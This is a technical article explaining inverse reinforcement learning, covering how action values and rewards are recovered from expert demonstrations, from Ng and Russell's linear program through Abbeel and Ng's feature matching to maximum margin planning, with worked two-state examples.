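# Recovering action-value functions from observed behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning

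## Action values and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a numerical reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, the researcher starts with behaviour, such as a log of a person driving, and infers the reward. Most methods estimate this reward directly. A smaller family estimates an action-value function, which assigns each action in each situation a number for how well the agent will do in the long run if it takes that action.

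Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because many tasks are easier to do than to specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the examples of walking and driving, which people do easily but would struggle to describe with a reward function. Even getting a robot to insert a peg using camera images requires a non-trivial reward function. Demonstrations, however, can be easy to collect. A car maker, for example, can gather them from its customers.

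### States, actions and values

Both directions model sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on how the modeller describes the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. One of its examples is a robot that collects empty cans. The states are high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running out of battery gives a reward of −3 because someone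 then has to rescue the robot.

The chapter also calls the assumption behind the model the "reward hypothesis", which holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same assumption, so fitting a reward or an action-value function to a person's behaviour means assuming that the person's aims take that form.

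A policy $\pi$ gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters. With $\gamma$ below 1, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to the finite total $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that:

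$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The optimal action-value function, $Q^*$, is the same quantity when the agent follows the best policy after its first action. Under the best policy the value of a state is simply the largest $Q^*$ in it. Putting that into the formula gives the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

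The optimal value of an action in a given state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. For a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1, this system of equations has exactly one solution. Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that the optimal action values are unique even when several policies are optimal. Much of the argument below depends on this uniqueness.

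$Q^*$ is also more convenient than the state values, because an agent can choose the action with the largest $Q^*$ value in its current state without knowing the transition probabilities. With only the state values, it must first work out where each action leads.

A small example with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, shows how action values are calculated. Stay keeps the agent where it is, and move always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$, and the only reward is 1 for staying in B. From B, the best plan is to stay forever, which earns $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots = 2$, so $Q^*(B,\text{stay}) = 2$. From A, the best plan is to move and then stay in B. The move earns nothing and delays the return of 2 by one step, which halves it, so $Q^*(A,\text{move}) = 1$. Staying in A for one step before moving halves the return again, so $Q^*(A,\text{stay})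 = 0.5$. Moving from B earns nothing and leads to A, where the best return is 1, so $Q^*(B,\text{move})$ is also 0.5.

### Learning the values when rewards are visible

Forward Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, learns $Q^*$ from experience, without prior knowledge of the rewards or transition probabilities. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, the agent updates one entry in its table of estimates: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)]$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the bracketed term, a one-sample version of the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. In the two-state world, with a table of zeros and $\alpha = 0.5$, staying in B once raises that entry to 0.5, staying again raises it to 0.875, and further repeats bring it closer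 to 2. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They concede that the last condition is strong, but argue that no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy under a weaker one.

A table of action values is impractical when the state is a screen full of pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ with weights $\theta$, which takes in recent frames and has one output per action. Training reduces the squared gap between the network's output and the Bellman target. The target also comes from the network, so it shifts as the network learns, unlike the fixed labels in supervised learning. The 2013 system computed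 targets with the weights of the previous iteration. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) used a separate target network, a copy with weights $\theta^-$ refreshed only every $C$ steps, and minimised $\mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big]$. It drew training transitions at random from a store of past experience, which breaks up the correlation between consecutive frames. This deep Q-network passed 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games, and did worse without either the store or the target network.

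### What changes when the rewards are missing

In the inverse problem, the observer has a record of states and actions, usually with the state that followed each action, but not the reward $r$. The Q-learning update and the deep Q-network loss both require $r$, so neither can be computed. The observer therefore needs an assumption about the expert, which is the field's word for the observed agent, whether or not it acts well. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, make the standard assumption that the expert acts optimally for some reward that the observer cannot see. In their setting, the observer cannot ask the expert what it would do in other states, but may also have a second batch of transitions, from any source, that gives some information about how the environment behaves.

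A good expert in the two-state world starts in A, moves to B, and stays there. Its log contains no stay in A and no move out of B, so two of the four action values have no direct evidence. Forward Q-learning needs repeated samples of every action in every state, but a competent expert's log contains little besides the actions the expert prefers.

An observer can try to extract a policy, a reward, or an action-value function from such a log, and each has different uses.

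A policy is enough if the aim is to do the same job in the same environment. The simplest way to get one is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions from states, without using the dynamics. With a finite set of actions, this is classification. It is easy to implement and trains stably. According to *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), its weakness is that small errors compound. A slightly wrong action takes the learner to a state that the expert rarely visited, where its next guess is worse. In apprenticeship learning, the aim is a policy that performs as well as the expert's under the unknown reward, even if the learner never identifies that reward and does not copy every action.

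A reward can be used to plan in new environments or under extra constraints, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, but they warn that many rewards explain the same behaviour and may lead to different policies in the new setting. In the two-state world, suppose the effects of the two actions in A are swapped, so that "stay" now takes the agent to B and "move" leaves it in A. An agent that follows the old policy, or picks the largest of the old action values, keeps choosing "move" and never leaves A. An observer who knows that the reward is 1 for staying in B can solve the altered problem and find that "stay" is now the right choice in both states.

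The drawback of inferring a reward is that getting a policy from it still requires running a reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs data or a simulator. Piot and colleagues used only fixed records in their comparisons. When those records contained only the expert's transitions, the solver they used to turn inferred rewards into policies often gave poor results.

An action-value function is intermediate between a policy and a reward function. Choosing the action with the largest value in each state gives a policy without further planning. The function also ranks the actions that the expert did not take, which a list of recommended actions does not. With some knowledge of the dynamics, it gives a reward too. The method of Garg and colleagues trains one action-value function and derives both the policy and the reward from it.

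### Solving the Bellman equation for the reward

The step from action values to reward is a single rearrangement. The Bellman optimality equation has the reward on the right, next to the discounted value of what comes after. Subtract the second term from both sides:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

This is the inverse Bellman equation. An action's value counts everything that follows from it, and taking away the part that comes later leaves the part that comes now. Applied to the four numbers from the two-state world, it gives:

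| State and action | Next state | Action value | Best value in next state | Half of that | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, move | B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, stay | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, move | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The calculation recovers the original reward exactly, but it uses the discount factor and the transitions as well as the action values, and an observer may not know the discount factor or the transitions. When outcomes are random and their probabilities are unknown, Piot and colleagues replace the average value over all possible next states with the value of the one that occurred. This gives a reward estimate for each recorded transition that is correct on average, though any single estimate depends on which next state the agent happened to reach.

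The right-hand side of the equation accepts any function $q(s,a)$, not only a true $Q^*$. Its output, $R_q$, is called the implied reward of $q$. Moving the subtracted term back to the other side shows that $q$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for an MDP with reward $R_q$. That equation has only one solution, the optimal action-value function for $R_q$, so $q$ must be that function. Piot and colleagues use this fact to connect classification with inverse reinforcement learning. If a classifier's scores rank the expert's action first in every state, then those scores are the optimal action values for some reward, and the expert is optimal under that reward. The scores need not come from anything resembling reinforcement learning. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) turns this link into a formal equivalence. Under suitable definitions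 of both problems, the inverse Bellman operation pairs each solution of one with exactly one solution of the other.

The reward implied by a set of action values may do no more than reward copying the expert. Suppose a classifier, trained on the expert in the two-state world, gives a score of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to the other one. The best score in every state is then 1, so the subtracted term is always 0.5. The implied reward is 0.5 for moving from A and for staying in B, and minus 0.5 for the two actions the expert never takes. In general, such scores imply a reward of $1-\gamma$ for copying the expert and $-\gamma$ for anything else, whatever the transition probabilities are. This reward is valid, since the expert is optimal under it and the scores are its true $Q^*$, but it loses the fact that only B was worth anything. If the effects of the two actions in A are swapped again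 and the agent plans with this reward, move still earns 0.5 a step, for a discounted total of 1, while stay comes to 0, so the agent remains in A forever.

The same construction works for any deterministic rule of behaviour, however foolish. If the rule's actions are scored 1 and all others 0, the rule is optimal for some reward. Finding a reward that makes a person's behaviour optimal is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the person was pursuing anything, and a good fit does not support the reward hypothesis.

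For an agent that follows a fixed policy $\pi$, optimal or not, the equation uses the average over next actions under $\pi$ instead of the maximum. In vector form, it is $r = (I - \gamma P^\pi)\,Q$, where $P^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between state–action pairs. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) gives a short proof that, for a fixed policy, this relation between rewards and action-value functions is one-to-one. Each row of $P^\pi$ is a probability distribution and $\gamma$ is below 1, so $I - \gamma P^\pi$ has an inverse. The inverse is the series $I + \gamma P^\pi + (\gamma P^\pi)^2 + \dots$, and applying it to $r$ gives the expected sum of discounted future rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states the result for bounded functions on more general state spaces, and Garg and colleagues prove it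 for "soft" values, which also give the agent credit for acting unpredictably.

The two versions can give different rewards for the same action values. Suppose an agent in the two-state world always stays where it is, even in A. Under that policy the action values are 0 for staying in A, 1 for moving from A, 2 for staying in B and 0 for moving from B. The fixed-policy equation recovers the true reward from these values. The version with the maximum gives minus 0.5 for staying in A and for moving from B, though the true reward for both is 0, because it uses the value of moving from A, which the agent never does. Recovering a reward from learned action values therefore requires knowing which policy the values are based on after the first step.

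## Early methods: inferring a reward that explains a policy (1998–2004)

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed inverse reinforcement learning as a research problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Control theorists already had a version of the problem, called "inverse optimal control", which lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace to Kalman, who posed it in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input. One of Russell's motivations, according to LessWrong, was that people and animals have no visible reward function, so a scientist who wants to model them has to infer one from their behaviour. Another was that a machine that learns from a demonstrator could infer the demonstrator's reward as an intermediate step.

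According to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell also argued that rewards transfer better than policies. Abbeel and Ng went further in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), writing that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward, rather than the policy or the value function, is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. Given that view, it made sense for early researchers to look for a reward and use action values only for calculation.

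### When a reward explains a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formulation of the problem for Markov decision processes. They began with the case where the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's action in every state, but not the reward $R(s)$, which depends only on the state.

Write $P_E$ for the matrix whose row $s$ lists the probabilities of each next state when the expert acts in $s$, and $P_a$ for the same matrix under an alternative action $a$. Let $V$ be the state values under the expert's policy. The expert is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve on its policy in any state, which means that its own action has the highest $Q$ everywhere:

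$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_E(s' \mid s)\,V(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s' \mid s)\,V(s').$$

The immediate reward is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and so does $\gamma$. As the robotics course slides by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show, this leaves $P_E V \ge P_a V$, with one inequality per state. The expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as the ones the alternative leads to. The values themselves satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_E V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R$. Substituting this into the inequality gives Ng and Russell's condition:

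$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every alternative action } a.$$

The observer knows everything here except $R$, and $R$ enters linearly.

The two-state world needs a small change to fit this setting, because its reward of 1 was for the action of staying in B. Suppose instead that the agent receives $R(A)$ whenever it is in A and $R(B)$ whenever it is in B. The expert moves from A to B and stays there, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ its values are $V(B) = 2R(B)$ and $V(A) = R(A) + R(B)$. In both states the expert's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A. The condition is therefore $V(B) \ge V(A)$ in both, which reduces to

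$$R(B) \ge R(A).$$

The intended reward, 0 in A and 1 in B, satisfies this condition, and so does −100 in A and −99 in B. Every constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies it in any MDP, because no action can lead to a better state when all states are worth the same. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero reward degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal as well.

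However, limiting rewards to states rules out the reward for copying the expert, which can make any deterministic policy optimal but must depend on actions. For example, suppose an agent in the two-state world always stays where it is. Staying in A is optimal only if $R(A) \ge R(B)$, and staying in B is optimal only if $R(B) \ge R(A)$. Only constant rewards therefore explain its behaviour, and under those it would do equally well by moving.

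Komanduru and Honorio show that when no reward makes the expert's actions strictly better than the alternatives, an observer who has to estimate the transition probabilities cannot reliably find a reward that explains the policy. A tiny estimation error can change the answer, and no finite number of samples is enough. When some reward does make the expert's actions strictly better, a variant of Ng and Russell's method needs on the order of $n^2 \log(nk)$ samples, for $n$ states and $k$ actions, to find a reward that makes the expert optimal under the true dynamics. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that at least on the order of $n \log n$ samples are needed. Both results concern finding some reward that explains the policy. Later theory of identification addresses whether that reward is the expert's own.

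### Choosing one reward from many

Ng and Russell needed a rule for picking one reward from all those that pass. They chose the reward that separates the expert's action most clearly from its nearest competitor, with a penalty on large rewards. As Komanduru and Honorio write it out, the program is to maximise

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq \text{expert}} \big(P_E(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

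subject to the optimality condition and to a limit $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. Here $P_E(s)$ and $P_a(s)$ are the rows for state $s$. Apart from a factor of $\gamma$, the first term adds up, over all states, the gap in $Q$ between the expert's action and the next best one. Without the limit, an observer could make the gaps as large as desired by multiplying the reward by a bigger number. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, favours rewards that are zero in most states. Everything here is linear or can be rewritten as linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the answer.

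In the two-state world, the program maximises $2\,[R(B) - R(A)] - \lambda\,[\,|R(A)| + |R(B)|\,]$. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and any $\lambda$ below 2, the solution is −1 in A and 1 in B. This is the intended reward doubled, with 1 subtracted from each state, and it has the same best policy. With $\lambda$ above 2, the solution is zero in both states, the degenerate reward that the program was supposed to avoid. The user has to choose $\lambda$ without direct guidance from the expert's behaviour.

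The action values in this solution also depend on the user's choices. Under the intended reward, $Q$ is 1 for moving from A and 0.5 for staying there, a gap of 0.5. Under the program's reward the gap is 1, and it would be 10 if the user had set $R_{\max}$ to 10. Two commuters who always take the same road leave the same record, even if one only slightly prefers it and the other would find the alternative disastrous. The program gives them the same reward, with the gap as wide as the limits allow. Ng and Russell fairly described their criteria as heuristics, since the order of the actions comes from the data but the selection rule sets the distances between them. Later large-margin methods apply a similar gap directly to scores for single actions.

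### Features and sampled trajectories

A table with one reward per state works only when there are few states. For large or continuous state spaces, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = \alpha_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d\phi_d(s)$, where a feature is a number computed from the state, such as a car's speed. The value of the expert's policy is then a weighted sum with the same weights, so the problem remains linear in the unknown $\alpha$. A continuous space has infinitely many states and therefore infinitely many conditions, so the algorithm enforces them only at a sample of states. The chosen features may also be too crude for any weights to make the expert exactly optimal. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the program therefore penalises violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, and limits the size of the weights.

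Both versions require the expert's complete policy, but an observer usually has only recorded trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes Ng and Russell's iterative algorithm for that case. The observer starts with a random policy as the only candidate and estimates how much reward the expert and the candidate collect from the starting state by averaging over many runs. A linear program then picks the reward weights that maximize the expert's advantage over the candidates. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the new reward, that policy joins the candidates, and the loop repeats. This algorithm compares whole policies instead of single actions. The Brown slides describe it as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

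Ng and Russell tried each version on a small problem. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public code repository, describes the three problems and repeats them:

- In a 5-by-5 grid, the agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, where it stops. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Given the policy and the dynamics, the repeated experiment recovered a reward close to the true one, which is non-zero in only one square.
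- In the mountain-car task, a car has to reach the top of a hill. Its state is a continuous position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until it arrives. The fitted reward used only the position, through 26 bell-shaped features, and it captured the structure of the true reward.
- In a continuous version of the grid, each action moves the agent 0.2 across a unit square, with noise, and the true reward is 1 in a corner region of 0.2 by 0.2. The sampled-trajectory algorithm produced what the repository calls "reasonable solutions".

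These tests are easy because the penalty favours sparse rewards, and the true reward in the grid is zero almost everywhere. The Gradient reproduces plots by Ng and Russell in which a larger $\lambda$ gave a simpler estimate. The results are much weaker evidence that the method would work on a human driver, who weighs many things at once and makes mistakes.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but used it to match the expert's performance rather than to find the expert's reward. Their paper gave apprenticeship learning its standard form. They assume the true reward is $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a vector of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the unknown weights $w^*$ add up to at most 1. The expert must be trying to maximise this reward but need not succeed.

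The central quantity is a policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of each feature over the states it visits:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

The value of the policy is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. In the two-state world, let one feature be 1 in A and the other be 1 in B. An expert that starts in A, moves to B and stays there has feature expectations $(1, 1)$, because it spends one step in A and its discounted time in B is $0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$. An agent that stays in A forever has $(2, 0)$.

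If a learner's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's $\mu_E$, then for every allowed set of weights

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The true weights are among those allowed, so the learner does at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the expert, even though nobody knows $w^*$. This turns the problem into one of matching a vector of averages, which the algorithm does as follows:

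1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights $w$, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

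Step 2, the inverse part, maximises $t$ subject to $w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu_j + t$ for every earlier policy $j$, and $\|w\|_2 \le 1$. The limit on the length of $w$ makes this a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine solves the same problem to find the boundary that separates two groups of points by the widest gap. Here the expert's feature expectations form one group, those of the earlier policies form the other, and $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) still presents the step this way.

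Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which needs no quadratic-programming solver. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu_0$. After each new policy, it moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and the new policy's feature expectations. The next weights are the difference $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$.

When the loop stops, the designer has a list of policies. At least one of them comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under the true reward, but the algorithm cannot identify which one. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout. The mixing weights come from a second quadratic program, which finds the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations that is closest to $\mu_E$.

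For the two-state expert, the algorithm needs only one new policy. It starts from the policy of staying put, with $\mu_0 = (2, 0)$, and step 2 then gives weights of about −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B. The best policy for that reward is to go to B and stay, which matches the expert exactly. The true weights are 0 and 1, but the algorithm has no step that moves its weights towards them.

A policy can match an expert's feature expectations without behaving like the expert. Suppose the expert instead alternates between A and B at every step, so that its feature expectations are $(4/3, 2/3)$. Starting again from the policy of staying put, the algorithm finds the policy of going to B and remaining there. It then stops, because a mixture of the two policies matches the target. The mixture stays in A forever with probability 1/3, and goes to B and remains there with probability 2/3. It has the same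 expected return as the expert under any reward on the two states, but it never alternates between them.

Guaranteeing performance is still sensible. Arora and Doshi point out that two rewards can differ everywhere and lead to the same policy, and that two policies that differ in a single state can perform very differently if that state is critical. They recommend judging a learned policy by the value it loses under the true reward, which is possible only in tests where the researcher knows that reward.

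### How many rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions of the algorithm stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof shows that, as long as the learner is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the expert's feature expectations, each round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor. A second theorem covers an observer who has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recorded trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert if the number of trajectories $m$ satisfies

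$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Neither bound depends on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. The second is very conservative, though. It requires about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, explain why the projection method works. The feature expectations that an agent can achieve form a convex region with flat sides, and the learner looks for the point in it closest to $\mu_E$. Computing the whole region is impractical because an MDP has $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. The Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956, avoids this by repeatedly finding the point of the region furthest in a given direction. Here, finding that point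 means solving the MDP for one candidate reward. The projection method is a case of Frank–Wolfe. Zahavy and colleagues added steps that remove weight from bad earlier policies, which cut the number of rounds, as a function of $\varepsilon$, from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ (up to a logarithm) to order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The guarantee depends on the choice of features and their scale. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows only in proportion to the largest error in that approximation. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that the guarantee holds only if the designer has scaled the features in the same way as the true reward does. If the designer records each collision as 0.01 instead of 1, a learner that crashes far more often than the expert can still look close to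 the expert. The true weight on collisions must also be 100 times larger to express the same aim, which may break the limit on the weights and invalidate the guarantee.

### A grid world and a driving simulator

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward of random size, and the 64 features showed which region the agent was in. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Over 40 runs, the projection version converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

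They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three ways of imitating the expert directly. One copied the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule per region, either the expert's most common action there or a random choice weighted by how often the expert took each action there. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed, and it needed fewer still when given the regions that had rewards. The methods with one rule per region never performed as well, because a good policy needs different actions within a region.

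The comparison gave apprenticeship learning an advantage. Its planning step used an exact solver with the true transition probabilities, while the imitators had only the demonstrations. The features also had exactly the same structure as the true reward. Abbeel and Ng say that they were mainly interested in how many demonstrations a learner needs, and the result clearly shows that a handful can be enough when the learner has a model of the world and the right features.

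The second test was a highway simulator. The learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the authors demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, some of them deliberately dangerous. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. The table gives some of their results, with the feature expectations scaled so that the lane figures add up to 1.

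| Style | Collisions: driver / learner | Weight on collisions | Right lane: driver / learner | Weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 / 0.0001 | −0.0767 | 0.5983 / 0.6041 | 0.0318 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 / 0.1332 | 0.2340 | 0.4700 / 0.5759 | 0.0576 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | −0.1056 | 0.7058 / 0.7447 | 0.0929 |
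| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 / 0.0569 | 0.1079 | 0.2908 / 0.2666 | 0.0590 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 / 0.0542 | 0.0094 | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | −0.5099 |

The learner reproduced all five styles in a recognisable form. The weight on collisions also distinguishes two drivers who had the same collision figure, 0.06. It is more than ten times larger for the driver who left the verge to hit cars than for the driver who ignored them.

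Other weights are harder to interpret as goals. The middle-lane driver's instructions did not distinguish between the left and right lanes, yet the weights are −0.2765 for the left and −0.5099 for the right. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights, and say only that the values generally make intuitive sense. The experiment also had no true reward to score the learner against, and a person chose the final policies, so the simulator results show that the method can imitate a style but do not test the performance guarantee.

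### Action values inside the loop

Both methods calculate action values, but neither fits them to the demonstrations. Ng and Russell's linear program computes $Q$ from the candidate reward using $V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}R$, so the observer has to know the transition probabilities. Their sampled-trajectory algorithm doesn't need the transition matrix, but it has to run new policies, which requires a simulator or access to the real environment.

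Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes action values in its planning step. In each round, a new $w$ defines an MDP with a different reward, and a solver such as value iteration computes the best policy and its action values from scratch. The demonstrations affect these values only through $\mu_E$, a list of $k$ averages, so the algorithm never raises an action's value because the expert took that action in that state.

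Arora and Doshi report that solving the MDP takes up most of the time in each round, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. The driving experiment ran 30 rounds for each of five styles, so it had to solve an MDP of a simplified highway about 150 times. An observer with a log of the expert's actions, but no model of the environment and no simulator, could not have computed these solutions.

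## Large-margin losses on the expert's actions (2005–2010)

Abbeel and Ng's margin separates the expert's feature expectations from those of other policies, and computing each new policy requires a full planning run. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers narrowed the comparison from whole policies to individual routes, and then to individual actions. With a margin between actions, a learner can fit a score for every action from a log of states and actions, without a planner or a model of the environment. Like an action-value function, the scores assign one number to each state and action, but the training never uses what happened after the action.

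### Margins between whole routes

The technique comes from structured prediction, a branch of machine learning in which each answer consists of many linked decisions. Taskar, Chatalbashev and colleagues (2005), in *Learning Structured Prediction Models*, use the example of assigning reviewers to papers. Each paper needs a fixed number of reviewers and nobody can review more than a certain number, so a program has to judge the assignment as a whole. It gives an assignment $y$ the score $w \cdot f(y)$. The features $f(y)$ count, for each word, how often it appears both on a reviewer's web page and in the abstract of a paper that the reviewer receives. The learner looks for weights $w$ under which every past assignment $y_i$ beats all the alternatives:

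$$w \cdot f(y_i) \;\ge\; w \cdot f(y) + L_i(y) \quad \text{for every possible } y.$$

The loss $L_i(y)$ counts the decisions in which $y$ differs from $y_i$, so the more mistakes an assignment has, the further below the correct one it has to score. There are too many assignments to check one by one, but checking the one with the largest $w \cdot f(y) + L_i(y)$ is enough. Finding it is the same kind of problem as finding the highest-scoring assignment, with $L_i(y)$ added to the score.

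*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) applied this to robot navigation, where the answer is a route. A teacher draws example routes on a map, and the learner looks for costs (negative rewards) for map features, such as slope or vegetation, that give the teacher's route the lowest total cost. In the simplest version, the loss of a route is the number of cells on it that the teacher did not visit. If the teacher's route has a cost of 10, a route with three such cells must have a cost of at least 13.

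Write $\xi_i$ for the teacher's route on map $i$ and $f(\xi)$ for the sum of the features along a route $\xi$. The learner minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(w \cdot f(\xi_i) - \min_{\xi}\,\{\,w \cdot f(\xi) - L_i(\xi)\,\}\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

In each round, the algorithm subtracts the loss from the cost map, which lowers the cost of every cell off the teacher's route, and a planner finds the lowest-cost route on the altered map. The algorithm then raises the cost of the features on that route and lowers the cost of the features on the teacher's. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to Search*, describe the subtraction as a handicap that forces the learner to try harder in training, so that it performs better once the handicap is removed.

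The handicap also rules out the degenerate answer that troubled Ng and Russell, in which every cell has zero cost. With zero costs, the planner on the altered map leaves the teacher's route to collect the discounts, which makes the term in brackets positive. The penalty on $\|w\|^2$ serves the same purpose as Ng and Russell's limit on the size of the reward. Without the penalty, larger weights alone could produce a margin of any size.

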